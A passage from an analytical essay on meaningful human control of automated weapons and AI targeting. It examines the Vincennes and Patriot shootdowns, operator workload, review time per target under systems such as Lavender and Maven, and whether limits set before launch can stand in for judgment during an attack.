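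The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, nearly nine times the 25 seconds in the example. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, judged that the captain really had less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats took up most of his attention until the aircraft was within ten nautical miles (about 19 km). The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

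Some of the checks the crew did make gave them very little information. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, and the captain took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. But the airliner's pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the civilian emergency frequency. Either an attacker or a busy airline pilot might fail to answer, so silence was weak evidence of which one the crew faced. The anti-air warfare coordinator also had a sailor look for the flight in a timetable. The sailor did not find it, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late.

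Other people came closer to the truth. An officer on the *Vincennes* stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two crew members judged that it was an airliner. They recalled reporting this to the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* decided the aircraft was no threat to that ship, partly because it would not pass close by. That was an easier judgment, because the *Sides* was not in the aircraft's path or fighting gunboats. Still, correct information existed nearby and did not reach the person who needed it.

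The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was closing, had come from a military airfield and would have counted as possibly hostile even if nobody had mentioned an F-14. If Crowe is right, accurate altitude data might not have saved the airliner, because the captain would still have lacked proof that the aircraft was harmless. Both reviewers thought the decision to fire was reasonable given what the captain had been told.

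The crew's mistaken understanding of the situation also persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot system can do much more of the engagement by itself. It has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the crew intervenes, and a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement. Hawley traces the automatic mode's control logic to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where its radar also detects friendly and civilian aircraft. When the US Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode. The Army became more confident in that mode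 after using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but could not persuade the Army's developers to be more cautious.

In March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the jet met the classification criteria as it began its descent towards its base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq much more closely.

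A transponder reply would have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted type of identification, but it had not loaded the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was isolated in this way, not that it fired automatically. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the aircraft as friendly.

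The crew had about a minute to decide. The jet's flight path was changing, so it would probably have been classified differently if they had waited, but they did not know that. As far as they could tell, a missile was coming straight at their radar. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

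According to the British inquiry, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone approved the shot. The Tornado shootdown is therefore an uncertain example of a failed veto, although ICRAC presents it as one. The later shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 is a clearer example. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. A radar then registered a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

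Commanders had improvised a safeguard that turned a routine order into permission to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its own seeker detected the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a jet. According to other accounts, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, even a careful comparison of the jet's flight path with the label would not have saved the jet, because the track on the screen was not the jet's.

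An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the interceptor after launch, because it thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews had reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as commanders and instructors had taught them to do. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the errors to problems that began years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army never included this in crew training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews with such limited training.

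The Defense Science Board (2005), a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did damage. But the board found that encrypted identification had performed very poorly and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

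With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a tiny error rate can produce a large share of wrong engagements. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. A crew that had watched thousands of jets pass without incident might reasonably have thought that the system hardly ever mistook one for a missile. But the crew needed to know how often an alert was wrong, and that rate was far higher.

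### What happens to people who only watch

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, summed up the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the crews have to regain situation awareness, the psychologists' term for perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people who used an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, in a navigation task. When the system failed, poorer situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because automation had changed them from active users of information into passive recipients.

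Air defence differs from a navigation task, but Hawley describes the same problem in people who supervise automated weapons. They are slower to notice that something is abnormal and then need longer to take over. In the time budget above, a supervisor who needs ten seconds to work out what is going on has only 15 left for tasks that take 29. The budget assumed that someone was already watching the screen, which may be optimistic after hours without an incident. The Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* likewise finds that it is hard for operators to monitor a system and override its errors well.

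Practice in simulators is of limited help because the situations that call for a skilled veto are rare and hard to reproduce. After 2003 the Army added scenarios like the two shootdowns and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

The *Vincennes* crew, by contrast, were very busy and lost track of the aircraft because too much was happening at once. Keeping people busy is therefore not enough by itself. A supervisor needs to work on the air picture often enough to understand it, without also having to manage a gun battle.

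The crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data from their machines, while the Patriot crews trusted wrong classifications. In both cases, people expected an attack, received a report that fitted that expectation from a source they had learned to trust, and had no independent information in time. That source was a team of officers and sailors for the captain of the *Vincennes* and mainly software for the Patriot crews. Telling all crews to trust machines less would not have helped on the *Vincennes*, and telling them to trust machines more would have made the Patriot crews' mistakes more likely.

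Some of the remedies are therefore the same. Fogarty recommended letting the large Aegis screens show altitude directly and making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended a transponder check with a control authority after each take-off. Such measures save the supervisor seconds or prevent ambiguous cases, which is probably easier than teaching people to resolve them faster.

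### Whether a veto measured in seconds is judgment

Critics of the short veto argue that judging an attack means weighing facts that the machine may have missed or misread. In 25 seconds, a supervisor can learn little beyond what the weapon's screen displays. If the weapon has misread the situation, the screen will usually show the same error, and the supervisor will have no grounds for refusing an attack that the veto is meant to stop. The short veto may even do harm, because it allows a government to claim human control and leaves a junior officer to take the blame.

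Hawley's experience supports much of this. Air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. In practice, he writes, people consider the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and that it is unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex system even from better crews.

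The argument is weaker against vetoes that depend on one simple question. A supervisor who knows that a friendly jet is due to cross the area in the next two minutes can stop an engagement in a few seconds, because most of the thinking is already done. Trained people make many good decisions at that speed. Such vetoes are a real safeguard, but only against possibilities that someone has foreseen. They would not have helped the Tornado, because nobody had told the battery to expect one without a working transponder.

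Defenders of these weapons reply that people exercised judgment earlier, when they chose the automatic mode, the zone to defend and the criteria for a threat, and that the last few seconds are for carrying out that decision. Even if limits set beforehand can replace judgment during an attack, someone has to weigh them against the conditions the weapon will face. There is little sign in the Patriot record that anyone had done this for airspace full of friendly jets. The threat criteria came from a worldwide catalogue of missiles, not from an assessment of Iraq. The Army had moved to a mode that its own early guidance ruled out, and its crews had not learned about faults that its own tests had found.

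Defenders also argue that waiting can kill people. The captain of the *Vincennes* had in mind the frigate USS *Stark*, which an aircraft had attacked by mistake in the Gulf in 1987. After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot launch. Hawley thinks this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. By luck, no more missiles came, so the rule did no harm. He accepts that defending against a large salvo requires a high level of automation, and that operators who interfere too much could then cause losses.

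How sure a crew should be before firing depends on what else might be in the sky. Suppose a missile would kill 20 soldiers if it got through, and an interceptor would certainly stop it. If the track might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that it is a missile exceeds 9%. If it might be an airliner with 290 people, the chance must exceed 94%. Expected deaths are not the legal test, and no crew could calculate such odds during an attack, but the difference is too large for one threshold to suit both a battlefield closed to civilian traffic and a busy air corridor. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week of July 1988, according to the US Department of Defense investigation.

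The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions. That makes sense when operators have a minute to spare and a link to someone with better information. With 25 seconds and no such link, more control would mostly give them responsibility for decisions they cannot check. In those engagements, the defenders are right that any real judgment must come earlier, when people choose the mode, zone and criteria. Those choices therefore most need outside scrutiny, but the Department of Defense exempts many such weapons from its senior review.

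## Whether one person can judge many targets or many weapons

A missile crew has only seconds to decide because something is flying towards it. Staff who review target lists face no such deadline, but a small team with a long list may have just as little time for each target. An operator in charge of many drones has a similar problem whenever several need a decision at once.

### How many minutes each target gets

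If software nominates 100 targets a day, a reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each needs nearly 17 hours, far longer than a normal shift. At 20 seconds each, the whole list takes 33 minutes. The average time available for each nomination is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of nominations. Whoever sets those three figures therefore limits in advance how much judgment reviewers can exercise.

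The table gives the hours of review for three daily volumes, with the number of people needed on eight-hour shifts in brackets. The two larger volumes come from the US campaign against Iran in 2026.

| Nominations a day | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each | 1 hour each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.6 hours (1) | 17 hours (3) | 100 hours (13) |
| 342 (campaign average) | 1.9 hours (1) | 57 hours (8) | 342 hours (43) |
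| 1,000 (first day) | 5.6 hours (1) | 167 hours (21) | 1,000 hours (125) |

A sensible reviewer would not divide the time equally, so these averages would vary by target. If 80 of the 100 nominations are tanks in open desert and take two minutes each, a ten-minute average leaves 42 minutes for each of the other 20, which might be buildings in a town. A 20-second average gives the reviewer only about 33 minutes for all 100, so hurrying through the tanks would free very little time for the buildings.

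### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known dispute about review times concerns Israel's war in Gaza, where the army used two decision-support systems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender processes information about people, and accounts differ on how the army used its output.

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct and accepted the remaining errors in order to use the system. Lavender's mistakes reportedly included men who had the same name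 as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and checking that the target was male could not catch these mistakes.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The directives may well require this, but Abraham's sources described what reviewers did in practice.

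Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted, which is a matter of Israel's rules of engagement. That could be true even if the reviews were hasty. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence puts more names on the list, and unless the staff also grows, each name gets less review time. The two accounts also overlap, because Abraham's sources described an error rate that the army knew about and tolerated.

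Nobody seriously disputes that Israel used such software for targeting or that a person formally approved the strikes. Accounts differ on how long approval took and whether being listed in Lavender was, in practice, enough to make someone a target. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military does not appear to have published records that could confirm or refute it.

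If the figure is right, the lack of time was largely a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes 206 hours. At 10 minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which 26 people working eight-hour shifts could finish in a month. At an hour each, it would take 154 people a month. Those are small numbers for an army deciding whether to kill tens of thousands of people, even though trained intelligence staff are scarce in a war and the army needed them for other work.

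### Maven in the war with Iran

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war against Iran, according to Breaking Defense. That is an average of 342 a day, but the pace was uneven. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

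In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video, and analysts are responsible for validating its label. A user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike. The user therefore has at least two chances to object, but public accounts don't establish how many people examined a typical target in Iran, or for how long.

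The best evidence on staffing comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people on eight-hour shifts had reviewed all the targets of the first day in Iran and done nothing else, each target would have received just under 10 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would have received 16 hours. Neither figure describes what happened, because US Central Command had far more than 20 people and had prepared many of its targets before the war. But the comparison shows how much scrutiny could be lost if an armed force cut staff because a smaller cell had matched the larger one.

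CSIS nevertheless maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. The best argument for this comes from Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, who said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. On those figures, an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis, so a two-minute review with all the data on one screen might involve just as much thought.

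However, analysts who gather the data themselves probably learn some of its gaps, such as which photograph is old or which report has only one source. An armed force can also use the time it saves to strike more targets. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which suggests that US forces used much of the time saved this way.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, as saying that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. Feldstein did not say how many minutes, and the Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor on the performance of Maven, the targeting software. Maven could nominate targets faster than its operators can review them. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* gives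 an unofficial figure of up to 1,000 nominations an hour. At that rate, giving each nomination ten minutes would take 167 people working without a break.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182.

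A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but an official told KEYT that the command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Pentagon had not released any findings by late November, O'Connor reports.

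In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the military site next door (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). This is compatible with the American leaks about outdated intelligence, because the planners could have aimed at the building believing it still belonged to the base. The mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

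According to most of the leaks, the strike resulted from old information. The US had classified the building as part of a naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it, partly because the computer systems involved did not exchange data. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that intelligence officers are supposed to check old target files against newer imagery. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that it is common to start with outdated imagery, but that the first image is only the beginning of the work.

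The role of AI in the strike is less certain. Former military leaders quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that planners would have chosen the Minab base in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. But O'Connor cites media reports that include over-reliance on AI among the causes. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the Pentagon's findings.

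If the leaks are right, studying the same file for longer would not have saved the school, because the file described a naval facility. The reviewers lacked knowledge of the situation, and more time would have helped only if they had used it to obtain new images or search other databases. The number of targets may have made that harder. If updating one old file takes four hours, updating 1,000 takes 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of work for one week but not for several months, and planners had known about this base for years. The first day's pace is therefore weak evidence that haste caused the error.

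Better software might even have prevented it. Maven's main selling point is that it combines separate sources on one map, and if the software had shown the analyst's note beside the target, reviewers would have had a reason to stop. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them. Lewis thinks checking the results of strikes is more important than settling whether a person or a machine should decide.

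Officials have more clearly confirmed the use of AI in an earlier strike. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes an investigation by The Independent and Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The acknowledgement does not establish that the software caused his death.

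### One operator and many drones

So far the volume has come from software that proposes targets. It can also come from weapons, if one operator runs several of them.

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the upper limit on how many vehicles one person can handle. It equals the time a vehicle can manage alone divided by the time it needs from the operator, plus one. Suppose a drone can fly for four minutes without attention and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. During those four minutes, the operator can attend to eight other drones, so the limit is nine.

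An operator with nine drones has no spare time, so nobody should work at that limit. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, participants had significantly worse situation awareness and scored significantly worse on three measures of performance. The results suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator in the example should have no more than six drones.

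Field trials have involved much larger numbers. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested swarms of air and ground robots at military training sites built to resemble towns. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), one team developed a system for a single operator and up to 250 vehicles, and brought 183 to its final exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team set out to test whether one person could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres.

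Julie Adams and colleagues used body sensors to estimate the workload of the first team's operator while that person commanded a swarm of more than 100 vehicles. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the operator completed the missions. This is impressive, but the study tested only whether one person can direct a swarm. An operator could complete a mission without noticing that one drone had mistaken a civilian for a soldier, and many engagements could take place during a few minutes of overload.

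The Navy result and the field trials are easier to reconcile if the limit depends on how many decisions an operator must make, not how many vehicles they control. A swarm commander gives one order to a whole group, which then works out its own routes. The participants in the missile experiment had to consider missiles one by one. A hundred drones that patrol without needing decisions may be less work for an operator than six that each need a target approved.

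Drones are also likely to need decisions at the same moment, because they detect the same things. Suppose ten drones each select a different vehicle in a column, and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge each one. The operator cannot start on the last vehicle for four and a half minutes. If the drones are semi-autonomous, they wait, and some of the vehicles may escape. If they are operator-supervised and attack after 60 seconds unless stopped, the operator has time to judge two vehicles, and the drones attack the other eight before anyone has looked at them.

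When operators are overloaded, a semi-autonomous force therefore misses some opportunities, while an operator-supervised force loses its human check. The supervising operator's screen may look normal, and the abort button still works. Limiting how many engagements can be open at once would prevent this, provided that further drones must hold fire until the operator is free. Limiting each person to supervising at most 20 drones would not. The Geneva draft mentions limits on the number of engagements but does not tie them to what one person can follow.

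The Navy participants were mainly deciding which missile could reach which target in time. Judging whether the people around a truck are fighters probably takes longer, so the number of such engagements one operator can safely handle at once is likely to be lower. To find that number, experimenters would have to plant errors and count how many the operators miss as the number of simultaneous engagements rises.

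### Pressure from the organisation

Pressure from commanders can lead even operators who distrust the software to approve its targets. A quota can also be impossible to meet without approving bad targets. For example, if software nominates 100 targets, 70 of them are lawful and worth striking, and the commander wants 80 strikes, even perfect reviewers with no automation bias must either approve ten bad targets or miss the quota.

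The pressure tends to grow as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks, a force is working through its prepared target list and commanders start to ask how fast staff can generate more. According to sources that O'Connor cites, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington by July that the list in the Iran war was "mostly exhausted". It is not public whether staff then came under pressure to approve weaker targets.

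The easiest way to lengthen a target list is to lower the score at which software nominates a target. Suppose 95% of the 1,000 highest-scoring nominations are correct but only 80% of the next 1,000. The combined list is 87.5% correct, which a commander might find tolerable, but one in five of the added nominations is wrong, and the reviewers now have half as much time for each target. Commanders considering such a change need to know the error rate among the added targets, because it can be much higher than the average for the whole list.

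Organisations can also discourage refusal through how they design software and assess people. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, gives the example of an interface that takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, thinks no interface can protect judgment if hesitating damages an officer's career.

Talbert is mainly concerned with how software narrows the options before anyone reviews a target. Software that searches thousands of images and presents one building as the best target has already discarded the alternatives. A commander who sees only that building can approve or reject it, but cannot know whether the software also found a less populated site with the same military value. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, because even a sceptical commander cannot choose an option that never appears. Talbert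 therefore wants doctrine to state when software must show competing explanations and other targets.

Talbert also proposes that different people find and authorise targets, that the screen hide the software's confidence until the reviewer has made an initial judgment, and that whoever authorises a strike first give a one-sentence reason for it. These steps take time. If each sentence takes 30 seconds to write, the sentences for 100 targets take 50 minutes, while reviewing those targets at 20 seconds each would take 33 minutes. A force that requires the sentence without adding staff or cutting the list will probably get the same sentence for every target. Talbert acknowledges that people under pressure may comply only as a ritual, and that some of the safeguards won't suit defence against missiles or swarms.

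### Whether volume wears away restraint

Suppose an army solved all these problems and reviewed every target carefully. Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University and Shereshevsky argue that volume would still be dangerous. Shereshevsky sets out the reasoning:

1. The law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but it never obliges an army to strike a lawful target.
2. Armies leave many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they lack the capacity to attack them all.
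3. Decision-support software can find lawful targets much faster than people can. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a traditional process identifies 100 targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 a day, which is more than 180 times as many.
4. As capacity grows, practice moves closer to the legal limit, and destruction increases although no single strike breaks the law.

Policies that focus on individual decisions can leave a campaign's total harm unexamined. An officer might correctly judge that two expected civilian deaths are proportionate to the value of destroying one warehouse. If officers make 300 such judgments in a month, the expected toll is 600 civilian deaths, and it may be nobody's job to ask whether the campaign as a whole is worth that.

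Shereshevsky describes two possible legal remedies. States could presume a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define, and that an enemy that knew the threshold might place more of its forces among civilians. Dorsey fears that commanders will treat casualty cut-off values as a substitute for judgment, and a fixed threshold could have the same effect.

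One objection to Shereshevsky's argument is that armies have destroyed cities without any AI. Shereshevsky accepts that this is an open question, because in a bitter urban war an army without the software might attack just as widely, within the limits of what its people could do. Nobody has yet tested this theoretical argument against records of actual campaigns.

The strength of this argument probably depends on what limits an army's strikes. An army that shells whole districts doesn't need a target list, so better software would hardly change how much it destroys. Where bombs or aircraft are scarce, a longer list could even reduce harm, because a commander with 300 bombs and 1,000 lawful targets can choose those with the fewest civilians nearby. Software is most likely to increase destruction when an army has plenty of weapons but takes distinction seriously and attacks only what it has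 identified as a military target. Until now, the slow work of identification has limited how much such an army could strike.

The Iran campaign seems close to that description, but it does not clearly support the argument. US forces struck targets at a rate that would once have been impossible. Yet if the list was mostly exhausted by July, the software had not produced an endless supply of targets that commanders thought worth hitting. Running out of targets is not new either. O'Connor compares Cooper's report with remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War. Feldstein argues that leaders mistook the number of strikes for progress towards victory. If so, careful review of each target would not have corrected the mistake, because the reviewers' job was to decide whether a target was legitimate, while leaders decided how many to strike.

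## Whether judgment before launch can replace judgment during the attack

The strongest defence of current policy is that commanders could judge targets before launch if operators have too little time to judge each one during an attack. A commander may have hours to decide which types of target a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Defenders argue that within those limits nobody needs to approve each engagement.

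Türkiye took a similar position in Geneva on September 4, 2026, hours before the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report. According to a United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgment do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

Ordinary weapons partly support the argument, because commanders using them have always had to judge some attacks in advance. An artillery shell can be in the air for half a minute and a cruise missile for more than an hour, and often nobody checks the target again before impact.

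The defence rests on three premises:

1. The commander can foresee what the weapon will do.
2. The commander can foresee what will be in the area while the weapon operates there.
3. The commander can set limits under which any attack the weapon makes will be lawful.

All three can hold for one mission and fail for another with the same weapon.

### Predicting the weapon

Commanders' predictions rest mainly on tests. If a recognition program makes no mistakes in 300 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Either result applies only to the conditions tested.

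With such a figure, a commander can estimate how many mistakes to expect, but not where they will happen. A guided bomb that misses usually lands near the aim point, so planners can check what is there. A recognition program can make a mistake anywhere in the search area where something resembles the target.

Limits on time and area reduce the number of things the weapon can mistake for a target. Suppose a program mistakes one truck in 200 for a tank, and one truck a minute drives through the search area. The chance that it misidentifies at least one truck is about 5% over ten minutes and about 59% over three hours. A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage if the program is worse than the tests suggested. But an order to attack only tanks gives no extra protection against this error, because the same faulty program determines what counts as a tank.

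The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, doubts that users can foresee enough before launch. Its June 2026 campaign paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, warns that they "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where. That alone does not refute the case for relying on judgment before launch, because a commander doesn't need to know which tank a weapon will hit, only that everything it might hit is a lawful target.

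The ICRC's warning that AI makes weapons much less predictable is more serious. The ICRC singles out non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input. But a program that always gives the same answer to the same image can be just as hard to predict when it encounters a scene unlike any in its tests. Removing the randomness would make the tests easier to repeat but no more representative of the battlefield.

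Networks of weapons add another difficulty, because nobody can necessarily tell in advance which combination of parts will make up the weapon. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, examines the definition that the Geneva experts adopted in September. Under that definition, weapons and other equipment "operating together" count as one lethal autonomous weapon if they can find, choose and fatally attack a target while no operator intervenes. Sari points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another component may confirm it and a third may attack it, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. A network with eight sensors, four analysis programs and five launchers, for example, has 160 possible chains, so testers might examine every part and still never see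 the chain that carries out a particular attack.

### Weapons that learn during the mission

A weapon that keeps learning after launch differs somewhat from the one that testers examined. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS includes a rule against this, but it covers only changes that "significantly" alter the weapon's mission parameters. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that this qualifier drew objections in January. The qualifier could allow a large change made in small steps. For example, if a weapon extended its search area by 2% every few minutes, no single step would look significant, but the area would double after 35 steps.

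The term "mission parameters" may leave a bigger gap. Suppose a commander orders a drone to attack tanks in a valley until noon, and the drone adjusts its recognition program after every attack. By eleven it might treat tracked farm vehicles as tanks. On a literal reading, the drone would still have kept to its parameters, because the target type, the valley and the deadline would be unchanged. But the commander's prediction of its behavior would no longer hold.

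The simplest remedy is to freeze the recognition program before launch and let it learn only between missions. That would fit another provision of the December draft, under which states should review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Nobody can carry out such a review while the weapon is in the air. Acheson also records a call for new training when AI systems are updated, which makes sense because an update can invalidate what a commander knows about a weapon's failures. However, a weapon with a frozen program cannot adapt when the enemy changes its camouflage mid-battle.

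Türkiye reads the corresponding paragraph of the final report as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Navigation raises few problems. Self-protection could mean dodging a missile, but it could also mean attacking whatever launched it, in which case the weapon would engage a target that the commander had not described.

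The July 2026 version of the Geneva text required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A commander can often predict well enough how a fixed program will behave in conditions like those of its tests. It is much harder to predict the behavior of a weapon that learns in flight or combines with others in ways nobody has tried.

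### The tanks that scattered

The target area can change before even a perfectly predictable weapon arrives. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a drone swarm 20 minutes after scouts saw a tank formation, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Suppose the tanks have also driven into villages, among lorries and farm vehicles. The commander had ordered the drones to attack only tanks, within three kilometres of the sighting, for 30 minutes and no more than ten times.

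At 30 km per hour, a tank can be 10 km away after 20 minutes, so each one could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres. The commander's area covers 28 square kilometres, or 9% of that circle. If the commander keeps the area small, the attack may find no tanks, but enlarging it sends the drones over places that nobody has examined. A longer delay makes this worse, because doubling the time quadruples the area in which the tanks could be.

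| What the commander relied on | After the tanks have scattered |
| --- | --- |
| Limit of 3 km | Still holds, but the area now contains other things |
| Limit of 30 minutes | Still holds |
| Limit of ten attacks | Still holds, and caps the number of mistakes |
| Limit to tanks | Holds as far as the software can tell a tank from a lorry or tractor under cover |
| Judgment that these are the enemy tanks the scouts saw | Has expired: a lone tank may be another unit's, or abandoned |
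| Judgment that few civilians are near the targets | Has expired |
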